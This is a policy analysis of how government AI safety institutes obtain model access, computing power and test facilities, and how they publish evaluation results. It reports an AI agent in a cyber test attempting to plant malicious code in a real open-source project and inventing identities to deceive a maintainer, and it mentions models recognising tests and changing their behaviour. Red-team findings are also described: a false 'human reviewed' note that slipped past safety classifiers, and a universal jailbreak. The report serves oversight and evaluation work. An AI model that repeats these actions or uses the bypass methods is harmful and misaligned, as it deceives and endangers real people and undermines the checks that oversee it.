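Even a well-staffed institute can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, either by choice or because a law requires it. Most institutes rely on model access agreements, usually voluntary, under which a developer lets an institute test its models. The deals that governments announce with AI companies vary widely. Some let testers attack a model with its safeguards off, while others only commit the two sides to discussing methods. A simple count would put Japan and South Korea, with two deals each, at about half the British level, but it would miss these differences.

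### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the chatbot or programming interface that any customer can use. Testers can use it to observe how a model behaves and to attack its safeguards. It is poor for measuring dangerous abilities, because the safeguards are on. Testers also get access only when the model is released to the public, at which point criminals can use it too.

With early access to the same interface, an institute can run the same tests while the developer can still fix a fault or postpone the release. Early access is most useful to an institute that has already built its tests. A week is easily long enough for a run on Zero Energy, but not for the five months of work on the range.

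To measure a model's ability properly, testers need a version with the safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the American and British testers a series of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. The company also shared the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, which are programs that check conversations for dangerous content. With the scores, a tester can see whether each change to a prompt brings it closer to getting through, not just whether it was blocked. UK AISI confirms that both Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

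Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. The full text can help testers work out why a model did something. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the UK institute's cyber tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and read the model's reasoning. It often contained invalid arguments that the targets were simulated, which testers could not have seen from the model's actions alone.

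A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An institute that has them can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, without the developer seeing the questions. It can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or examine the model's internal activity for signs of a backdoor. None of the agreements described below publicly commits a developer to sharing the weights of a closed model. The US center's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which might involve installing a model on government computers, but the center hasn't explained how this works.

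Information about training is the rarest kind of access. It could show whether a model had already seen the test questions, which would inflate its score, or whether the developer had accidentally trained it to hide bad behavior. According to The New York Times, the UK institute's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs would not solve the problem of models that recognize a test and change their behavior. If so, even the highest level of access would not give testers complete knowledge, though it would give them more ways to look for the problem.

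Institutes don't always gain these kinds of access in order. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights but may know little about its training. The UK institute has seen confidential details of Anthropic's safeguards, apparently without having the weights. An analyst should therefore record every kind of access an institute has, not only the highest.

### The American and British agreements

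The US center has agreements with at least five developers. The first two date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the center planned to work closely with the UK institute in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The Trump administration kept these partnerships but renegotiated them to fit the center's new tasks.

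In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* gives more detail on the depth of access than the 2024 announcement did. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This total is hard to compare with the UK institute's 30 or more tested models, because one model can undergo several evaluations. The announcement also omits how long before release the center gets a model and who decides what the center may publish.

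Eight large developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the UK institute check their products before launch, but The Logic reported the following year that the institute had struggled to get access. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

An agreement on access to models may specify little about that access. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company is to give the UK's institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The memorandum lasts 36 months but is voluntary and not legally binding. It doesn't define "priority", which could mean access a month before release or only a day before, and it doesn't mention safeguards or the right to publish results.

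Access to models is also a small part of that memorandum, which mostly concerns AI in schools and public services, automated laboratories, and scientific tools for British researchers. The government is therefore a possible customer of the company whose models it tests. A clause meant to address this says that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind's chances of winning contracts.

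The institute and the company have a separate research agreement. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications and studies of AI's effect on the economy. Both this announcement and Google DeepMind (2025) mention work on monitoring models' written reasoning, which may give the institute's researchers more of that reasoning than customers see.

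Microsoft signed agreements with the American and British bodies at the same time. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work to test the company's most advanced models and their safeguards. The British agreement also covers how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations, according to UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*.

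### Agreements to exchange information

Japan's institute has memoranda with two of the same companies, but these agreements appear to offer much less. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an exchange of information with Anthropic on how companies can evaluate the abilities and risks of their models. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 agreement with OpenAI to exchange views on safety in particular industries, on evaluation methods and on cybersecurity. Neither summary mentions access to a model.

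South Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, the fourth institute to do so after those of the US, the UK and Japan. MLex (2026) reports that the two sides will share evaluation methods and develop tests that reflect the Korean language and society. The science ministry reached an agreement with Anthropic the same month that includes red-team evaluations of autonomous AI agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026). Those evaluations could be run on a public model.

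Australia and Anthropic describe their agreement differently. The published text provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" between Anthropic and bodies such as Australia's institute, but doesn't mention testing or access to models (Australian Government, 2026). Anthropic (2026) announced that it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations, but the memorandum is not meant to have legal effect, so it would not oblige Anthropic to take part. The best evidence of access will be whether the Australian institute ever tests an unreleased model.

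Australia may also learn about new models through the UK. The two countries agreed in May 2026 to share information on emerging AI capabilities and good testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Australian ministers could then learn what a new model can do, if the developer lets the UK pass on its findings, but this wouldn't give Australian testers a model to practice on.

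No access agreement between Canada's institute and a developer seems to be public. The institute may test models mainly through its partners, since its host ministry, ISED, lists joint testing with foreign counterparts among the institute's projects in *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

| Institute | Developers | Date | What the public terms provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Anthropic, OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Major new models before and after release |
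| US | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | May 2026 | Testing before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| UK | Anthropic, OpenAI | In force by April 2026 | Evaluation of models; both companies have given in-depth access |
| UK | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "Priority technical access" |
| UK | Microsoft | May 2026 | Testing of models and safeguards |
| Japan | Anthropic; OpenAI | October 2025; May 2026 | Exchange of information and views |
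| South Korea | OpenAI; Anthropic (with the ministry) | June 2026 | Shared methods; red-team tests of agents |
| Australia | Anthropic | April 2026 | Technical exchanges |
| Canada | None found | – | – |
| Singapore | Not established | – | – |

### The US executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that could change which part of the US government sees new models first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a testing system. They had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST, but the order doesn't name the US center.

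Under the order, the agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they may select together with the government. The order rules out using these provisions to require a license or approval for new models.

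Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer two days or none. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. In principle, the government could have a model for much longer than 30 days before its public release.

How the system works in practice is unclear. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders don't know how much time companies give the government, or whether the center's staff take part in the tests.

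The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. This would take extra time, but these centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding. The paper also calls for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because no such criteria exist.

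The order makes it harder to score the US on access. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now gives the center the job of leading "unclassified evaluations". If the most capable models go first to the NSA for classified tests, the US government's access could improve while its institute's access gets worse.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

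The EU AI Office has a legal right to examine models, which the British and American bodies lack. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, of which the office is part, demand documents and information from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Access can be through a programming interface or other technical means, and can include source code.

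Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access for an evaluation faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's duties for developers of these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for four months, too short a time to build much of a track record. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

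The law also leaves gaps for testing. It doesn't give the office a standing right to try every model before release, since the office's powers are for checking compliance and investigating risks. The duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, so a developer that keeps its newest model off that market may have no duties to the office for that model. A formal demand has to include reasons and a deadline, which suits an investigation better than a test in the last week before a launch.

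Voluntary access can be faster and deeper than access required by law. Anthropic describes daily contact with the American and British testers during critical phases, and frequent technical discussions. A regulator can compel a company to open an interface, but it would struggle to compel that sort of help. But a company can withdraw voluntary access at any time without breaking the law. Ideally an institute would have both voluntary access and the legal power to require access if a company stops cooperating.

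### Who received Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the US that could test Claude Mythos Preview. Other governments also wanted access, and some got it over the next two months. *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) reported on 22 May that Japan's government and companies would have access within two weeks. *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reported on 2 June that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was among a new group of authorized users.

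These countries received Mythos for cyber defence rather than safety testing. Japan was to use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems, and Canada's access went to the national cyber agency, not the AI safety institute. A defender needs the model to find flaws in software the defender runs. An institute needs to know how capable the model is and whether its safeguards hold, which requires different versions of the model and different tests. Counting every country with Mythos as having "model access" would give Canada the same score as the UK, even if Canada's institute never used the model.

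The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reported that in May South Korea became the third country to join GTAC, an OpenAI security program, but was still asking to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos to secure software. South Korea's institute has no obvious weakness that Canada's cyber agency doesn't share, and the two bodies do different work. The difference in access seems to reflect whom Anthropic and the US government were ready to admit first.

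### Whether access indicates capacity

There is still a good argument that access is evidence of capacity, because an unreleased model is a valuable secret and a developer has little reason to share it with people who will find nothing useful. Testers from the two governments found that a false note claiming that a human had reviewed a conversation could get it past Anthropic's classifiers completely. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many kinds of request, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had also learned of previously unknown weaknesses from government testers.

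The relationship with Anthropic also deepened over time, from consultations to testing at several stages of a model's development, as one would expect if the company found the testers useful. But Anthropic chose these examples itself and had an interest in looking cooperative. It also credits deeper access with making the discoveries possible, so access leads to useful findings as well as resulting from them. A skilled institute that no developer gives access to therefore has no chance to demonstrate its skill.

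The best evidence that an institute's access to models can change without a change in its capacity comes from autumn 2026. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. About two weeks later, Kelly reported a second refusal by Anthropic and one by OpenAI. By 10 November the institute was testing an unreleased OpenAI model again. The White House had asked for early access to stop, but the institute's budget and cyber range hardly changed over those weeks, and nobody has suggested that its testers became less skilled and then improved.

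The first refusal came soon after the July incident. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the UK testers recorded unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the 19 actions involved Mythos 5. In one of them, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. If Anthropic had lost confidence in the institute's ability to contain a model, the refusal would have been partly a judgment about capacity. But neither side has said so, and the White House's request is a simpler explanation for both companies' behavior.

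Developers' nationality also explains much of the difference in access between countries. The five developers with public US agreements are all American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. The US center has about an eighth of the UK institute's money and probably of its staff, but at least as many agreements. Japan's institute has 31 staff, close to the US center's 2024 figure, and no known access. The comparison with Japan is not clear-cut, because its institute could not have tested an unreleased model anyway.

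Access to models is better evidence of an institute's strength than lack of access is of its weakness. An institute that gets and keeps deep access to several developers' models is probably good at testing, at least if it is foreign to the developers and they have no political reason to favor it. An institute without access may be weak, or it may lack access because of the country it is in.

### Open-weight models as a check

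Open-weight models make it possible to assess an institute's testing skill separately from the access developers grant it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every institute can download the same files and test them without asking permission. An institute can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so it doesn't need the developer to supply a version without them. If an institute blames its lack of published tests on limited access, its work on open-weight models should show whether that is the whole explanation.

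The UK and US institutes pass this check easily. The US center published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Budd (2026), a letter from a Republican senator, cites both as examples of the center's value. The center later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for hacking ability and compared them with closed models. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 together, although they did so before its weights were due to be public.

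Japan's institute would have failed the check in April 2026 because it could not yet evaluate models itself, so lack of access to models was not its main problem. It is not established whether the institutes of South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and India have each published a serious test of their own on an open-weight model. The check confirms that the two institutes with the best access are also good at testing models, but it doesn't rank the others.

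This check isn't perfectly fair either. Large models need expensive hardware to run, so a skilled institute might fail because it lacks computing power. The UK institute's comparison also needed results for closed models, which are easier to get with privileged access. Governments have different reasons to run these tests, too. The US center has instructions to track Chinese competition, and the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so it would probably publish more of these tests than an equally skilled institute without those instructions.

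The American center may also not be free to publish its test results. On 26 June, Budd wrote to the White House about reports, which first appeared on 9 June, that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings. Yet the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after 9 June. Perhaps the order didn't cover foreign models, or perhaps it took full effect only later in the summer. If it didn't cover foreign models, the center's public record would increasingly describe Chinese models, while its work on American ones remained unpublished.

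### A scoring scheme for access

The table scores three jurisdictions from 0 to 2 on five aspects of access, as of early December 2026. The scores cover the access each government's testers can get, including NSA testers for the United States.

| Aspect | Meaning of the scores | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 0: none; 1: one to three; 2: four or more | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Time before release | 0: none assured or recorded; 1: less than two weeks; 2: two weeks or more | 1 | 1–2 | 0 |
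| Depth | 0: public interface; 1: safeguards removed or full reasoning; 2: also weights or training information | 1 | 1 | 2, on paper |
| Enforceability | 0: voluntary; 1: legal right without penalties; 2: legal right with penalties | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Freedom to publish | 0: government or developers block most results; 1: publishes without a guarantee; 2: guaranteed by law | 1 | 0–1 | Unknown |

The British score for time is based on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute received seven days before OpenAI published the model's system card. The American score is a range because the 30 days in the executive order is a maximum. The EU gets 2 for depth because the Commission can demand source code and training documents, whether or not it has done so.

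It is better to keep the five scores separate and mark which describe rights and which describe practice. Adding them up would put the EU first, with at least 6 points to the UK's 5, which would be strange because the UK institute has repeatedly tested unreleased models, while the EU's points come mostly from powers that are a few months old. Each score also needs a date. The UK's score for time before release, for example, could have fallen to 0 in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly withholding new models from its institute.

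## Computing power and testing facilities

An institute that has obtained a model still needs somewhere to run it and something to test it on. A closed model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the institute can buy usage like any other customer or get it free. The institute needs its own computing power, or compute, more when it tests open-weight models, retrains a model to remove its safeguards, or studies a model's internal activity.

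Compute is usually measured in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one graphics processing unit, a type of AI chip, running for an hour. Suppose a large open-weight model needs 16 chips. Running one copy continuously for four weeks would take about 10,750 GPU hours. Running ten copies for the same period, to finish many attempts quickly, would take about 107,500.

Cyber tests need servers that can imitate a whole company's computers, and a way to stop the model from reaching real ones. The UK institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, unlike the July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people. Secure rooms and networks are also meant to keep unreleased models, developers' confidential documents and dangerous results from leaking. An institute without them may have to turn down material that a developer would otherwise share.

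Testing AI models in biology and chemistry sometimes requires a laboratory. An expert can judge whether a model's instructions look right, but only an experiment can show whether a beginner could follow them. Researchers can give some beginners a model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group carries out a harmless procedure that takes similar skills to a dangerous one. An institute doesn't have to own the laboratory, so it is more useful to know how soon it could get access to one than whether it has its own.

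### Owned, reserved and donated compute

An institute that owns its chips can choose what to test and when, and nobody can cut off its access during a test. But it has to pay for the chips in advance, they become outdated quickly, and many would sit idle between tests. Renting from a cloud company avoids these problems, though some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop models that institutes test.

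Time on a national supercomputer is usually free to the institute, and no AI developer can take it away, but other researchers want the same chips. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from the UK's public research funder, offers each project between 50,000 and 1,400,000 GPU hours, to use within six or 12 months. Spread over a year, the largest allocation equals about 160 chips running constantly. The smallest could run four copies of the imaginary 16-chip model for four weeks. A shared research machine may also be unsuitable for classified work or for a model a developer wants to keep secret.

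Credits from a cloud or AI company are the least secure kind of compute, because they expire and the company may not renew them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat evaluators as fully in control of their resources only if the provider can't withdraw those resources at will during the funded period. By this standard, a research grant gives full control and credits give partial control. The paper also cites earlier research on how people who depend on a company's resources may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

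Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects, which show how little the amount of compute can matter. Sunbird AI's project in Uganda, one of the two most independent, used about 20 GPU hours for its main study, paid for by a foundation grant. The team behind IrokoBench, a language benchmark, designed its own test but relied on short-term credits from five sources. In a third project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that ran on a single consumer-grade chip. The hospitals had no part in designing or analyzing the study, and a lack of hardware can't have been the main reason.

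### Compute at the UK institute

The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the UK's program for larger supercomputers. That figure is the value of the national programs as a whole, and the institute's share could be small. The full sum is 25 times the institute's average annual budget of £60 million, so adding it to the budget would make comparisons with other institutes meaningless.

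The £1.5 billion probably includes machines that the institute can't use today, and much of that compute may not exist yet. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) puts the investment in the AIRR's first stage at £250 million, mainly for two machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the AIRR 20 times its 2025 size by 2030, as well as a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. It is also unclear whether "priority" means a guaranteed number of chips or only a better place in the queue.

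In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised $250 million worth of compute over five years for AI safety research in the UK. Its uses will include safety tests of AI agents, according to Meese's *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026). It is unclear whether the institute will get any of this compute. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources* (2026) describes the recipients as academic laboratories, while the summary of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) describes Nvidia as supporting the institute. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), British cloud companies will provide the capacity, and Nvidia isn't giving grants.

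The pledge averages $50 million a year, more than 60% of the institute's original budget, so wrongly counting it would greatly overstate the institute's resources. The institute should disclose how much of the pledge it receives, if any, because Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies whose models the institute tests.

### The other institutes

Most of the available evidence on the other institutes is about what they can run or plan to build, and it isn't enough to compare them in GPU hours.

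| Institute | Evidence about compute and facilities |
|---|---|
| US | Agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments |
| Japan | Lacked the equipment to evaluate models itself in April 2026; plans to build a testing environment |
| Singapore | Has its own testing platform, which it used for a joint test in ten languages |
| South Korea | Has run models in a joint test |
| EU AI Office | Has run models in a joint test |
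| Canada | No documented model runs in joint tests |

The American center could have much more computing power than its entry shows. The Department of Energy owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and belongs to the center's national security taskforce, but that membership doesn't show that the center can reserve time on those machines. A joint test is evidence that South Korea and the EU had enough compute for that test, which may have needed very little. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada chose its role or was limited to it.

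### What Zero Energy cost

The UK institute's report of 1 December 2026 on Zero Energy, a test range, gives unusually good evidence of what one difficult test requires. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz describes three separately managed sections, for corporate work, system management and research. The defenses included signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.

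The model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network login details. Its goal was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research section's main administrator password, which would let it take control of the Windows machines there. The testers told it the goal and gave it no other guidance. Both Astra models built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

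The setup error, in a router, let the model make its connections look as if they came from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the model in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore poor evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with a foothold inside it.

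Another weakness came from the testing equipment. The institute switched off some Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. This may have made the task easier, since the goal was to steal a password hash. An institute with different equipment could have left those features on and reported a lower success rate for the same model.

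GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, or about $2.30 per million. The $50 in some reports is the cost of its fastest run. At each model's median cost, its 12 runs and the 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra total about $6,700. This excludes the failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and the twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, which an infrastructure fault cut short.

These figures leave out the cost of building the range and the time staff spent running the test and checking the results. If five specialists had spent the full five months on the range, each at £145,000 a year, the highest salary below the institute's senior leadership, their pay would have been about £300,000 ($400,000), or 60 times the cost of the 23 runs. For two specialists, it would have been 24 times the cost. Neither estimate includes servers, SpecterOps' work or the time of the government reviewers.

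Thesis9 points out that the five months were spent building the test, and the five hours of the fastest run were spent passing it. Some coverage contrasted the two figures as if the model had done the humans' work in a fraction of the time.

How long a range stays difficult matters more than what it costs to run, and models solved Zero Energy on its first use. Dividing the assumed $400,000 among the three models tested gives about $133,000 each. The institute's earlier ranges didn't stay difficult for long either. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the original's success rate on The Last Ones. The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

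A range that models can solve still has some value. The institute plans to try other developers' models on Zero Energy, and models that always succeed can be compared on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took a little over a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed. But a range that every leading model can solve no longer shows how strong a defense must be to stop them. When comparing institutes, it is therefore better to count the ranges that the best current models can't solve than all the ranges an institute has built.

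Building a range with outside help can also create a conflict of interest. On 5 November, five days before the institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. There is no evidence that this affected the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its security design. But few firms can do this work, and many of them will want AI companies as partners or customers, so institutes should publish their contractors' ties to developers.

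### What shared software can do

Smaller institutes don't have to build all their testing software themselves, because the UK institute lets anyone use and modify Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives each task to the model and controls which tools the model can use, and a "scorer" that marks the result. The scorer might check for an exact answer, run code that the model wrote, or have another model grade a long reply. Inspect also works with models from many developers, runs attempts in parallel and keeps a log of each one.

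Software of this kind lets a small team run an existing test on a new model within days, while a new institute's engineers could otherwise spend months writing and checking the same functions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the UK institute's evaluation tools. Shared software also helps comparison, because when two institutes run the same test with the same settings, their results are less likely to differ for purely technical reasons. But a fault in the scorer would distort both results, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than if the institutes had used separate tools.

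Inspect can't supply an unreleased model, the compute to run a large open one, a chemist to check the answers, or a test that is both difficult and secret. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate that model's score. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Secret data makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but also harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are any good. A small institute could run its own private questions in Inspect, for example on frauds common in its country, but it would still need people who know the subject.

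### Why compute is so poorly documented

Governments have to account for money and often answer questions about staff, but they face less pressure to report GPU hours. Compute is also hard to total, because an institute might pay for model usage from one budget, rent servers from another, and get supercomputer time and developers' credits for free. Even a complete total would be hard to interpret, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. The UK AISI home page mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no amount for either.

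Security justifies keeping some details secret. A map of an institute's networks would help an attacker, and a daily record of its compute use could reveal that it had just received a new model. An annual total of compute use, published months later, would pose neither risk. The UK government has already invited researchers to apply for allocations of 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours on national machines, and the UK institute's yearly total on the same machines seems no more sensitive.

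An institute could publish that total by type of chip, with the shares it owns, rents, reserves on public machines and receives as gifts. It could name the donors and state whether they can withdraw their support. It could also give the size of the largest open-weight model it can run without outside help, and the number of its cyber ranges that no model has solved. For tests it has already published, it could add the staff time spent building and running them to the cost of model usage. The UK institute has published the running costs for Zero Energy, but these were probably the smallest part of the total cost.

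## Published and unpublished test results

An institute could have plenty of money, staff, access and computing power without testing much. Its completed work is more direct evidence of what it can do, but outsiders see only the part it publishes. The UK institute kept most of its results within government and AI companies for its first two years, and the US center has published only a small share of its evaluations.

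### What to count

An institute's output can mean the models it tests, the reports it publishes, the methods others adopt, the faults developers fix because of its work, or the decisions its advice changes. An institute can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own rule for measurement.

| Output | Counting rule | How the count misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Count each named model once; list the risks tested and whether testing came before release | A quick check of one risk counts the same as months of work on several |
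| Reports published | Count only documents whose main purpose is to report how a named model did on a test | It falls when an institute keeps results private, even if testing continues |
| Methods others adopt | Count outside organizations that have used the method in their own published work | It favors general software over specialized or secret tests |
| Faults found and fixed | Count a fault once the developer confirms the fix, and record its severity | It rises when developers' safeguards are weak |
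| Advice that changed a decision | Count a decision only if whoever made it credits the finding on the record | It misses private advice and reassuring results |

Even counting models is difficult. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and later a newer version, which did better. Both versions count as one model under the rule, although the testers did the work twice. The US center counts evaluations instead, and one of its reports can cover several models, as its September 2025 report on DeepSeek did.

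The rule for what counts as a test report has to be strict because institutes publish much else. The AI Security Institute posted 41 items on its blog between January and 26 October 2026. Five were mainly about how particular models performed: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and a pair of open-weight models. Another five announced partnerships or grants. The rest included software, benchmarks, an incident report and studies of general questions, some of which also involved testing models. A looser rule that included any post involving testing could double the number of test reports, and counting all 41 posts would multiply it by about eight.

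Adoption by other experts is good evidence that they value an institute's work. The US center used The Last Ones, the British institute's cyber range, in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which counts as one adoption for the British institute. The same assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 software flaws, but neither institute gets credit for it because Carnegie Mellon University developed it.

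Counting faults can penalize testers for success. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so the share of models with a fault is 100% and can't be used to tell which models are safer. The effort needed to find a fault is more informative. For some types of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as past those of a model released six months earlier. If safeguards keep improving at that rate, a team whose skill stays the same will find fewer faults each year.

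Changed decisions matter most to a government but are the hardest to count. If an institute tells ministers that a new model doesn't need an emergency response, and they do nothing, its advice may have been very valuable but left no public trace. The Kimi K3 assessment may have had this effect. Politicians can also credit a report for something they had already decided to do.

### The British record

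According to the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

In one experiment, people without scientific training had to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

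AISI published mostly aggregated results and did not set out to compare particular models or developers. A minister could learn from the report that dangerous abilities were growing quickly, but not which model to worry about.

The Mythos Preview evaluation of April 2026 covered a single model, and AISI published it six days after Anthropic's announcement. It included capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On The Last Ones, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of that network, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking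 industrial equipment.

#### How far open-weight models lag

When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders have some time before an open-weight model, which lacks enforceable safeguards, can do the same. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated this lag. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then looked for an older closed model with a similar success rate and used the time between the two release dates as their estimate.

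GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The overall estimate of the lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The institute considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. One can't predict from this estimate how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

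How far Kimi K3 lags behind other models depends on the measure. According to NIST, it averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But it also completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

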